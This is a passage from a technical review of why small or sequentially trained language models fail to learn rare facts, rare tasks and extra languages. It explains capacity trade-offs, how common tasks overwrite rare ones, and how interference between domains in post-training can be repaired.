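This means a network can have ample space for a set of facts and still learn none of them, because each bit of capacity lowers the loss more if it is used for web text. It also means the network should start learning the facts suddenly as it grows or as their share of the data rises. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 for the web text they used. At that value, halving a small share r raises the required capacity by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the capacity lets the network learn facts that are about 2.4 times rarer.

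If the training data were all biographies, there would be no threshold. Each additional bit of capacity would store another bit of biography, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li found that knowledge grows in proportion to network size.

### The thresholds in experiments

Gu and colleagues tested the prediction by mixing synthetic biographies with web pages and training models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly. A model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies gave these results, averaged over three runs:

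| Share of biographies in the data | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing gives 0.4%, so the model had learned nothing about individual people at a share of 20% or less. These biographies contain about 46 bits each, or 15 million bits in total, which would take up only about a tenth of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

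The change was even sharper for a model with 410 million parameters trained on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, and about 80% when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues also held the share fixed and varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. This rise began at a smaller size when the share of biographies was larger. The loss on biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump does not come from counting only exact answers.

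Testing a data mixture on a small model can therefore mislead a developer, because the small model may get no benefit from a dataset that a larger model would learn well.

Accuracy stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long. Biographies made up 20% of the data in that run, and each appeared about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model also stayed near zero after each biography had appeared about 200 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which trained models only on biographies, 1,000 appearances were enough to reach 2 bits per parameter.

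The difference between junk data and web text supports the knapsack model. Junk about people who hardly ever appear contains almost nothing worth storing, so it should not take capacity from useful facts for long, and longer training did recover most of those facts. Web text has enough learnable patterns to keep a small network full, and longer training recovered almost none of the facts when they were mixed with it.

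Gu and colleagues also tested the theory by making some biographies common and others rare, then finding the frequency at which a model's accuracy fell below 80%. According to the theory, this frequency should fall with model size M in proportion to 1/M^(1+α). The predicted exponent was 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. Similarly, in the published Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models reliably answered questions about more obscure real people and things, as measured by views of their Wikipedia pages.

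The theory assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, but real training may not. As the share of biographies fell, the number of updates needed to reach 40% accuracy rose steeply. At a share of 25%, training took more than twice as many updates as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. Slow learning could cause some of this increase, and an experiment of finite length cannot show that a network would never learn the biographies. But slow learning alone would not explain why the threshold frequency varies with network size nearly as the theory predicts.

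### Two remedies that add no parameters

In the knapsack model, a fact just below the threshold needs only a small increase in frequency to cross it. Gu and colleagues tested two ways to raise a fact's frequency without increasing the total share of biographies.

The first is to throw some of the biographies away, so that the others appear more often. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at 20% of the data:

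| Biographies kept | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The percentages appear to count everyone in the original set, including people whose biographies had been removed. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies learned roughly 94% of the facts in them. Raising the share of biographies instead, to 30% of the data, lowered the model's average score on five general tests by 2.1 points, and the model still learned almost no biographies.

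The other remedy is to restate the facts in a shorter form, so that they appear more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people and added lines that contained only a name, a birth date and an occupation. They used the mixture to further train a model pretrained on general text, with biographies making up 10% of the data. The model learned about 4 times as many facts when the short lines amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, and about 20 times as many when they amounted to 30%.

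Both remedies change the objective, so these improvements do not show that the original failure was a defect. A network trained on half of the biographies is no longer penalised for failing to learn the other half. The original network may well have been the best of its size for the original mixture, in which case its failure was a capacity trade-off. But the developer could have avoided most of the damage by choosing a better mixture, just as giving a neglected task more weight in the objective can restore performance on it.

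The loss on web text fits the theory less well. If biographies displace web text, this loss should rise when the model learns them. It did rise, from 2.668 with the full set of biographies to 2.688 with half of it, but it rose just as much with 62.5% of the set, when the model learned almost none. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they do not show how much web knowledge the biographies displaced.

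### Many languages in one network

Adding languages to a network also reduces the capacity available for each, but limited capacity is harder to separate from other causes here. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* reports 390 training runs of a network with 1.49 million parameters that rewrites online spellings such as "tmrw" in standard form. The score is 1 if the network makes every correction without adding errors, and 0 if it does no better than leaving the text unchanged.

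Over ten languages, the average score was 0.312 when the network learned one language at a time and 0.316 when it learned two together. The average then fell steadily to 0.191 with twelve languages. The score for English dropped from 0.384 on its own to 0.088 with eleven others.

In a control experiment, the total amount of training data stayed the same as the number of languages increased. The score fell by about 52% from its peak, compared with 40% when the data grew with the number of languages. This rules out the growing amount of data as the cause of the decline. But fixing the total also left less data for each language, which could explain the steeper fall.

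A related problem in the main experiment is that every run ended after at most 8,000 updates of 256 words each. In that time, a network that learns only English can make up to 58 passes through its data, but one that learns all twelve languages can make only about 7. Some of the decline may therefore come from too little training on each language, one of the causes the paper groups together as "capacity".

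The results for Spanish and Italian differed from those for the other ten languages. The network made their text worse however many languages it learned, but it did the least harm when it learned eight to ten. Both languages had very few examples of words that needed correcting, and examples from other languages seem to have partly made up for this shortage.

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of training per language the same. Each layer of a *mixture-of-experts* network has several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only some of them for any one token. The network's *active* parameters are those it uses for a single token, and its *total* parameters include all the experts. Adding experts therefore increases storage with little extra computation per token.

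Dag and colleagues trained 64 configurations with 93 million to 590 million active parameters, 1 to 32 experts per layer, and 1 to 200 languages. They measured how much the loss on the same 12 languages rose when the network was trained on 200 languages. With 32 experts, the increase was 83% smaller than in an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters.

Each language had the same amount of training in both cases, so this is better evidence of a capacity limit than the decline in the spelling experiment. Other studies confirm that experts add storage. Allen-Zhu and Li found that, counting all parameters, an ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a network with 32 experts per layer, even though the network with experts used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested published models on obscure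 facts and found that the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models predicted their scores better than the active number did.

However, experts can also reduce interference, because different languages can use different parameters. The 83% may include both effects, and it is an average. In one representative case, Dag and colleagues found that bringing the average loss back to its earlier level still left many of the original languages with higher loss than before.

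### Facts and rules of conduct

A shortage of storage is a good explanation for missing facts because facts are hard to compress. In Li's example, a founding year with about 500 plausible values takes about 9 bits to store, and a better training method can't reduce that by much. Skills are easier to compress because one procedure can cover many cases.

Published models support this distinction. According to Li, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. Yet across 100 open models, Li found no measurable improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall. Small models from 2023 therefore probably had the capacity for much better skills without giving up facts.

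A simple rule, such as replying in the user's language, may take even less capacity than a skill. In the earlier example, a feature that kept replies in Portuguese lowered the total loss by 0.01. If this rule takes 10,000 bits, the size of 1,250 characters of uncompressed text, each bit lowers the loss by 0.000001. In Gu and colleagues' mixture with 20% biographies, each biography appeared about once in every 160 million tokens, so a bit of biography lowered the average loss per token by about 0.000000006. The rule would lower the loss more than 100 times as much per bit, so the best network would store it long before the biographies.

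The 10,000 bits are an assumption, because none of these studies measured how much capacity a rule of conduct takes up. The nearest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on three-digit addition. Accuracy rose from 77% to 94%, while the adapter stored only about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples. An adapter trained on the correct answers instead reached similar accuracy and stored about 193 bits. This shows that behaviour can improve without much memorisation, but the measure leaves out whatever the adapter learned about addition in general.

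A rule can also take more capacity than its wording suggests, because the network has to recognise when the rule applies, handle exceptions such as requests for a translation, and be able to do what the rule requires. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating the slope of a line, so a network can also fail to learn a simple procedure if examples of it are too rare.

A lack of storage is less likely to explain why a network fails to follow a common, simple rule than why it fails to recall a fact. More likely causes are conflicting examples, too few examples of the right behaviour, or a failure to generalise from them.

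## Why small networks lose rare and complex tasks

A small network can fail to learn a task in a large mixture even though it could learn that task alone. *Why Larger Models Learn More*, by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, gives two reasons, based on an artificial problem simple enough to solve mathematically and on language models. First, learning common, simple tasks lowers the loss more for the capacity it uses, so the small network with the lowest loss leaves out rare and complex ones. Second, during training, the many updates for common tasks erase what the network has just learned about a rare one. The first is a capacity trade-off, but a better training method might prevent the second without a larger network.

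### What more data cannot fix

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. Researchers describe this with formulas called scaling laws. For a model with P parameters and D tokens of training data, a common version is

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

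More data shrinks only the last term. With unlimited data, the loss would still be E + A/P^α, which is higher for a small model than for a large one. If α is one third, for example, the middle term is twice as large in a model with one eighth of the parameters.

A small model can be worse at a task because it learns more slowly, in which case more data would let it catch up. But if its errors on the task are part of the loss that a model of its size never removes, however much data it trains on, only a larger model would help.

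The formula doesn't show which tasks make up that part. A small model might be slightly worse at everything, or learn most tasks well and a few not at all. Huang and colleagues built their artificial problem to find out which happens.

### The utility ranking

Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. There are usually 32 tasks, and each involves computing values that depend on its own section of the list. The network has much the same design as the one Hu and colleagues analysed. A shared layer, here called the encoder, compresses the list to N numbers, and a separate decoder for each task computes the answer from them. In most experiments the most common task supplied about 62% of the examples and the least common about 0.06%. The training program generated new examples for every update, so the training data never ran out.

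A task's answer depends on several features, which here are independent patterns in the input. A feature's strength is how much the task's loss falls when the network represents it, and its utility is that strength times the task's share of the examples. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Its loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it leaves out.

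The proof starts from the fact that, for any encoder, the best decoders recover everything the encoder passes on, so the loss depends only on what the encoder drops. If one of the N numbers carries a blend of two features, it lowers the loss by a weighted average of their utilities, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The network can therefore minimise the loss by giving each number to a single feature, starting from the top of the ranking.

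Suppose there are two tasks, one with 92% of the examples and one with 8%. Each has four features, with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The ranking is then:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.920 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.230 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.102 |
| 4 | Rare task, first feature | 0.080 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.058 |
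| 6 | Rare task, second feature | 0.020 |
| 7 | Rare task, third feature | 0.009 |
| 8 | Rare task, fourth feature | 0.005 |

At width 3, the best network learns nothing about the rare task, because swapping the common task's third feature for the rare task's first would raise the total loss by 0.022. At width 4, the network has room for the rare task's first feature, so it learns 70% of that task's signal (the sum of its feature strengths).

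The network of width 3 is large enough for the rare task. If trained on that task alone, it would learn the first three features and capture 96% of the signal.

Adding examples of the rare task can have the same effect as widening the network. If the rare task has 15% of the data and the common task 85%, the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.150 and the common task's third has 0.094. A network of width 3 then learns the rare task's first feature instead of the common task's third. The switch happens when the rare task's share of the data passes 10%.

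If the common task had an endless series of features with strengths 1/25, 1/36 and so on, a network would need a width of about √((1 − q)/q) to learn the first feature of a rare task with a share q of the examples. That is about 10 for a task with 1% of the examples and 100 for one with 0.01%.

Small networks lose complex tasks for a related reason. The signal of a complex task is spread over many weak features. If a task has 30% of the examples and ten features of strength 0.1, each feature has a utility of only 0.03. A task with 8% of the examples and a single feature of strength 1 has a utility of 0.08, so the network learns it first, although it is almost four times rarer.

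Before this theorem, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. The utility ranking also counts how much a feature helps each time it is used, much as the knapsack model of stored facts counts the value of each bit.

### How well the ranking predicts training

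The theorem describes the best possible network, which training might not find, though training came close in the artificial problem. In the simplest test, Huang and colleagues gave each of the 32 tasks a single feature of equal strength, so a network of width N should learn exactly the N most common tasks. They trained networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64, and the results matched the prediction to within the gaps between those widths.

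They also varied the tasks' complexity, making the rarest tasks the most complex. The number of features needed to capture 90% of a task's signal then ranged from 2 to 12. Frequency alone no longer predicted what a network would learn, but utility still did.

Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 updates to a million, but the networks still did not learn the missing tasks. Tasks near the top of the ranking had a loss close to zero by the end of the standard run. Tasks that did not fit stayed at about the loss of a network that always predicts the average answer, and showed no sign of improving. In this problem, a small network learned some features and missed others entirely, rather than doing slightly worse at everything.

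Language models may not drop features so completely. The network in the theorem is linear, which is why a blend of two features never beats the better one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) analyses networks that represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with each other. The best allocation in these networks keeps the most important features largely separate but still partially represents less important ones. A rare skill might therefore become unreliable in a small model instead of disappearing.

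### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

A batch that contains rare examples moves the parameters a little towards the rare task, and many updates for common tasks follow. If the network still has much to learn about those tasks, these updates are large and can move the same parameters back before the next rare example arrives. Huang and colleagues describe this as an update-and-forget loop.

They work it out for a network with one neuron and two unrelated tasks. The neuron resembles a pointer that can aim at the common task, at the rare task, or somewhere between them. Let θ be its angle away from the common task. Each update for the rare task increases θ, and each update for the common task reduces it. If θ is small, then after G common-task updates in a row

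θ_G ≈ θ_0·e^(−2ηG)

where θ_0 is the starting angle and η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, the neuron keeps 82% of its tilt towards the rare task after 100 common-task updates, but only 14% after 1,000. In a network with two neurons, one neuron settles on each task and the rare task survives.

Wider networks escape the loop because they can fit the common tasks almost completely, after which those tasks hardly move the parameters. To make this precise, Huang and colleagues define the *residual* δ as the signal in the common tasks that the network has not yet captured, weighted by how common each task is. If u is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, the size g of the gradient from the common tasks satisfies

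g ≤ 2·√(u·δ)

Reducing the residual by a factor of 100 lowers this limit by a factor of 10. If the residual is zero, the common tasks exert no pull.

The formula gives only an upper limit. A narrow network that has found the best solution for its common tasks still has a large residual, but the average gradient from those tasks is zero. Whether it can learn a rare feature then depends on what happens after a rare batch disturbs it.

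The rare feature competes with the weakest common feature that the network represents. Call the utility of that common feature μ_N in a network of width N, and suppose the rare feature has strength λ in a task with share π. If the rare feature takes over a fraction f of the weakest feature's place, the total loss changes by

f·(μ_N − π·λ)

When μ_N is larger than π·λ, the loss goes up and further training reverses the change. The *critical width* is the smallest N at which μ_N is no larger than π·λ. In the two-task example, π·λ is 0.080, and the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.102 at width 3 and 0.058 at width 4, so the critical width is 4, the same as in the ranking.

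### The same number of examples, further apart

The ranking depends on how common a task is overall, not on when its examples arrive. Huang and colleagues used this to test the overwriting account separately. They withheld the rarest task's examples for a fixed number of updates, then put them all into one batch. With a gap of 1,280 updates, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rare task. The task's overall frequency and utility were the same for every gap.

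Narrow networks learned something about the rare task from each batch that included it, but lost almost all of it before the next one. Wide networks kept more and built on it. Every network lost more of what it had learned about the rare task when the gaps between these batches were longer, but the effect was far stronger in narrow networks. The common tasks were almost unaffected.

When the tasks also differed in complexity, networks of medium width learned the lowest-utility task only if the gaps were short. These networks evidently had enough capacity for the task, so they failed with long gaps because the search did not find a solution.

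Forgetting may not explain the whole effect of the gap. Huang and colleagues capped the gradients and used AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps updates to a similar size even when the gradient is large. One batch with 400 rare examples therefore moves the parameters much less than 400 times as far as a batch with one. Longer gaps would reduce the total effect of the rare examples on the parameters even if the network forgot nothing.

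Language models also forget facts between exposures to them. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter model from the openly published OLMo family forgot new facts faster when it trained on smaller batches, so the facts had to appear more often for it to keep them.

### Two invented tasks in real language models

Huang and colleagues next trained OLMo models with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text so they could control exactly how often each appeared.

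Huang and colleagues picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. An example of the comparison task consists of two of these tokens and a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In "address analyze pony", "pony" indicates that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. They trained the models on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half, where a model cannot answer by recalling training examples.

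The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a model received about 5,000 examples over 50,000 batches, roughly one for each training pair.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than small ones. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies showed *grokking*, in which a model memorises the training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

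Comparing models at the same loss on ordinary text helps distinguish slow learning from a lasting deficit. When a batch contained 10 to 100 comparison examples, models of every size had about the same loss on the task once they reached the same loss on ordinary text. Size only made learning more efficient. With one example per batch, the smaller models kept pace at first, but one by one their loss on the task levelled off while larger models continued to improve.

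The timing of the examples mattered here too. Models that saw 100 examples together every 100 batches ended with a higher loss on the task than models that saw one example in every batch. Short gaps between appearances of the task made almost no difference.

### Inside the models

A small model might have learned the comparison task without using that knowledge in its answers. To check, Huang and colleagues looked for the features that the successful models used.

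For the comparison task, these models arranged the 100 tokens in order of value along a single direction in the output of the first layer. When Huang and colleagues changed a token's position along this direction to that of another token, the model answered as if it had been given the other token in 96% of cases, which shows that it relied on the ordering.

For modular addition, the models represented numbers as positions on circles. Adding a number means moving around a circle, and the count returns to zero after 99. The numbers wind around each circle at a different rate, and Huang and colleagues counted how many rates they could detect across the layers.

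Both kinds of feature were clearer or more numerous in larger models and in models that had seen more examples. They also correlated with accuracy on new pairs. The small models therefore seem to have failed to learn the task, rather than learning it and losing access to what they had learned.

To look for overwriting, Huang and colleagues selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the comparison task. They then compared the direction of the change to these neurons that would most improve performance on the task with the direction of the change produced by an actual training batch. They measured the match by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

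In the model with 1 billion parameters, the gradient from batches that contained the task had a similarity of 0.08 to the task direction, with a spread of 0.02. The part from ordinary text had an average similarity of less than 0.0001, with the same spread. In the model with 20 million parameters, ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text moved the small model along the task direction about as much as the task moved the large one, but with much more variation. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes the small model's signal as drowned in noise.

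This is weaker evidence of overwriting than the experiments with gaps. The average of 0.10 is positive, so ordinary text did not consistently push the small model away from the task, but the large variation from batch to batch could prevent learning. Unrelated directions tend to be closer to perpendicular when there are more parameters, so a larger model should show less overlap even if nothing else in its training changes. This is one way extra width could protect a rare task, so it is not really a rival explanation.

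### What better training could recover

In the two-task example, the network of width 3 can represent the rare task but does better on the whole mixture when it doesn't learn it. No network of that width can learn any of the rare task without giving up part of the common one. This competition between the tasks is a capacity trade-off in the strict sense.

It is less clear that the small language models were on their Pareto front. The order of 100 tokens contains only about 525 bits of information, which would take up a tiny fraction of even the smallest model's capacity. But a model can still leave out a small task if other tasks lower the average loss more per bit. At one example per batch, each bit used to store the order would lower the average loss less than a tenth as much as a bit of biography did in the 20% mixture that Gu and colleagues used, and their 70-million-parameter model learned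 none of those biographies. By this rough estimate, leaving out the comparison task could be optimal for a small model.

Better training can prevent overwriting when a network has spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on Spanish and added a penalty for any change in their predictions on text they had generated before. This is a form of *replay*, the inclusion of old material in new training. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model with 6 million parameters, pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had almost no spare capacity and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

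If the 20-million-parameter OLMo model trained on all 210 billion tokens, it trained on about 7,000 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 45 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may also have had little spare capacity, so replay or a better order of examples might not have stopped it from losing the rare task.

Ordinary training can fall far short of the best possible trade-off, as an experiment with a larger model shows. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general-knowledge text as mathematics. When the mathematics came first, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to 18.5% and then fell to 0.8% as the model trained on the general text. Mixing the two throughout training gave a score of 27.7%.

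Li and colleagues then doubled the weight of the mathematics loss relative to the knowledge loss, without changing the data. The GSM8K score rose 11 points to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%. The MMLU gain is small and comes from single runs, but even if that score had stayed the same, the model would have improved at mathematics with no measured loss of knowledge. The plain mixture was apparently well short of the best achievable trade-off between these two tests.

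*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two optimizers, Muon and Adam, on data in which some facts were much rarer than others. Networks trained with either optimizer learned the common facts well, but those trained with Muon learned the rare ones better, which the paper attributes to Muon's more even updates. The optimizer, as well as the model's size, may therefore affect how common a task must be in the training data before a small language model starts to learn it.

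The learning rate when rare data arrive may also affect how well a network learns them. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) added a fixed amount of mathematical text to the later training of a 630-million-parameter model. The model learned the mathematics best when the learning rate stayed high after this text first appeared and fell only near the end of training.

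*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) builds directly on the work of Huang and colleagues. Harwani and Zheng trained image classifiers on random labels for 30,000 updates and then mostly on correct labels for another 120,000. Small networks largely forgot the random labels but still ended with lower accuracy than networks of the same size that had started on correct labels. The difference almost vanished in wide networks. Since small networks could reach the higher accuracy after a different start, limited capacity alone does not explain their failure.

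Harwani and Zheng found a similar effect in language models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English. To counter it, they replaced 30% of the updates throughout training with batches of English. In models with 1 billion parameters, this lowered both the loss on English and the average loss over the two kinds of text. It also raised English's share of the updates from about 38% to 56%, closer to the even split in their test, so some of the improvement may come from the changed ratio rather than from the earlier exposure to English.

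Huang and colleagues present their account as a partial explanation of why larger models learn more, since what a network can represent and how efficiently it learns from each example also matter. In the language models, they varied only task frequency because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task. They did not test larger or heavily over-trained language models. Their invented tasks were about as frequent as tasks that OLMo models already learn, and much rarer tasks might behave differently. They also studied only pre-training, although interference occurs in reinforcement learning too.

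They suggest that making a task more frequent in the data may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. This works in the two-task example, but a network of width 3 loses the common task's third feature as a result. A training method that only prevents overwriting would avoid that loss, but it could help only a network that still has room for the task.

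## Interference between domains in the post-training of language models

Post-training usually covers several domains, such as mathematics, programming, question answering and creative writing. Developers train on these together or one after another, and they often add a new domain to a model they have already trained. Training on the new domain can damage skills the model learned earlier.

While a model trains on question answering, only its answers to those questions affect the reward. An update that makes it worse at mathematics doesn't lower the reward, so nothing in that stage reverses the change. Common tasks overwrite rare ones in much the same way during pre-training, but a stage of post-training can run for hundreds of updates without any mathematics problems.

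The damage alone doesn't show that the network lacks room for both skills. If it does lack room, restoring its mathematical ability should make it worse at something else.

### Four domains in sequence

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Each domain had 5,120 training examples. They also trained four specialists, each on one domain, and a joint model on equal amounts of data from all four. The "refresh" in the table is a short stage of mathematics training after the whole sequence.

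| Model | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| After code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| After mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| After question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| After writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| After the mathematics refresh | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |
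| Joint training | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 |
| Each domain's specialist | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 |

Training on code alone raised the mathematics score by 16 points, so domains can help each other. After the mathematics stage, the score almost matched the specialist's. Training on question answering then lowered it by 6.6 points, and training on writing lowered it by another 2.2, while the code score hardly changed.

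### Small changes on shared routes

Ding and colleagues measured the gradients for question answering and mathematics during joint training and found that their cosine similarity stayed close to zero, so the two domains did not pull the network as a whole in opposite directions. The gradients consistently conflicted in some attention and feed-forward modules and consistently agreed in others. The whole-network measurement hid this pattern, although the similarities within modules were also small.

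Training also left between 77% and 89% of the parameters in each specialist almost unchanged. The neurons that changed most were mostly different for each domain. For each specialist, the researchers took the 10% of feed-forward neurons that had changed most. They measured the overlap between two specialists as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of that size.

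The domains overlapped much more in the neurons they used. Among the tenth of neurons most active in each domain, mathematics and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, the highest of any pair. Writing had an overlap of less than 0.3 with the other domains. Changing a neuron for question answering can therefore affect mathematics, even if mathematics training never altered that neuron, because the model uses it for both.

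Domains that share a neuron can help or harm each other. Where training on code and training on mathematics both changed a neuron strongly, they mostly moved it in similar directions, which fits the large benefit of code training for mathematics. Training on mathematics and training on question answering moved their shared neurons, on average, in opposite directions in some early layers and in similar directions in some later ones.

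### Slope and curvature

A small change can do a lot of damage if it goes in a sensitive direction. Let g be the gradient of the mathematics loss at the end of the mathematics stage, and δ the change that later training makes to the parameters. The mathematics loss then changes by

g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

where H is the average curvature of the loss along the way. The first term depends on the slope at the start. The second depends on how quickly the slope changes. Mathematics training ends near a low point of its own loss, where g is close to zero, so the second term can dominate.

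Suppose the mathematics loss near this low point depends on two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Moving the first parameter by 0.1 from the low point raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. The gradient is zero at the low point, so comparing gradients there would not reveal this difference.

The same example shows how a short refresh could work. With a learning rate of 0.005, each update on mathematics halves the error in the first parameter but reduces the error in the second by only 0.5%. After ten updates, 0.1% of the change to the first parameter remains, compared with 95% of the change to the second. If question answering relies mostly on the second parameter, the model recovers its mathematical ability and keeps what it learned about answering questions.

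Ding and colleagues prove a version of this result under assumptions that real reinforcement learning does not fully meet, because the optimizer adapts its steps and the objective shifts as the model changes. Their measurements support it in part. At the end of the mathematics stage, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as strongly along a direction they had picked out as harmful as along comparable random directions, but by the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along the harmful direction had turned negative. They did not measure the average curvature over the whole path, which the formula requires.

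### What the repairs cost

The refresh raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Code and question answering rose very slightly, and writing fell by 0.56. A network with no spare capacity should not behave like this, because the capacity for an eight-point gain in mathematics would have to come from something else.

The refreshed model is the same size as the model after question-answering training, but it scores higher in all four domains, by about six points in mathematics and four in writing. Its leads in code and question answering are tiny and come from single runs, so they may be chance. If they are real, the earlier model was inside the Pareto front for these four domains, and its loss of mathematics was a defect rather than a necessary trade-off among them. The refreshed model might still have lost some other skill that nobody tested.

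The speed of the recovery is weaker evidence. The refresh took 135 updates, compared with 180 for the original mathematics stage, so the model could have relearned a lot rather than regained access to something it still stored.

A second repair involved no training, so relearning cannot explain its results. After the model had been trained on question answering, Ding and colleagues reset selected parameters to their values from the end of the mathematics stage. They chose neurons that both domains used heavily, that question-answering training had changed a lot, and that the two domains had pushed in opposite directions. Resetting 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the mathematics performance lost during question-answering training, while resetting random neurons recovered none. When they included attention parameters and reset 9.8% of the units, they recovered 57.4%.

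This larger rollback lowered question answering by only 0.13 points. Undoing the whole stage would have restored all the mathematics but lost the full 1.8-point gain in question answering. More than half of the damage therefore came from changes that contributed very little to the new skill. In a capacity trade-off, the changes that harm mathematics should be the ones that improve question answering.

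Which neurons are selected seems to matter less than which layers they are in. Selecting neurons only by how heavily both domains used them worked just as well, as long as the number selected from each layer stayed the same.

The pattern also appeared in a small Phi-4 model, but much more weakly. Training on question answering lowered its mathematics score from 48.14 to 47.56, and 45 updates on mathematics raised it to 48.76 with almost no effect on question answering.

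### The gap that joint training leaves

Joint training avoids long stages without mathematics, yet it left mathematics two points below the specialist and code four points below. The network could be too small to learn four domains without some loss. But the joint model also had less practice at mathematics, which could explain the mathematics gap as well. Only a quarter of each joint batch was mathematics, and by the checkpoints that Ding and colleagues selected, the joint model had trained on about 66,000 mathematics prompts, counting repeats, compared with about 134,000 for the specialist.

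Training on question answering and then mathematics, without the other domains, gave scores of 65.33 in mathematics and 63.00 in question answering. Both are close to the specialists' scores, so a model with 4 billion parameters can learn these two skills together with little loss. None of the models matched all four specialists at once, so there may still be a small capacity trade-off across all four domains.

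Other work makes even that less likely, at least for other sets of domains. *CARE-RL* (2026) reports that a single 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 in mathematics, 46.9 in chat and 38.1 in instruction following, while specialist models of the same size scored 61.7, 45.1 and 38.6. Ordinary training in stages did weaken an earlier skill, as the instruction-following score fell from 38.6 to 36.7 after the chat and mathematics stages.

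The order in which a model is trained on different domains can affect its accuracy more than any gap between joint models and specialists. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), average accuracy in mathematics, science and logic ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the order. Accuracy in mathematics was higher with the best order for that domain than with mixed training, while science and logic did better with mixing. Changing the order adds no parameters, so limited capacity cannot explain the 14-point difference.

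### Mixing against merging

Developers can also combine domains by training a specialist model for each one and then merging the specialists into one network of the original size. They can combine the specialists' parameters directly or use *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate the specialists' outputs.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares merging specialist models with training one model jointly on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. All the models started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had been fine-tuned on 14 million examples and averaged 48.0 on nine tests. The specialists, each tested only in its own domain, averaged 60.2. The jointly trained model averaged 61.2, and the best merged model, which used distillation, averaged 61.6.

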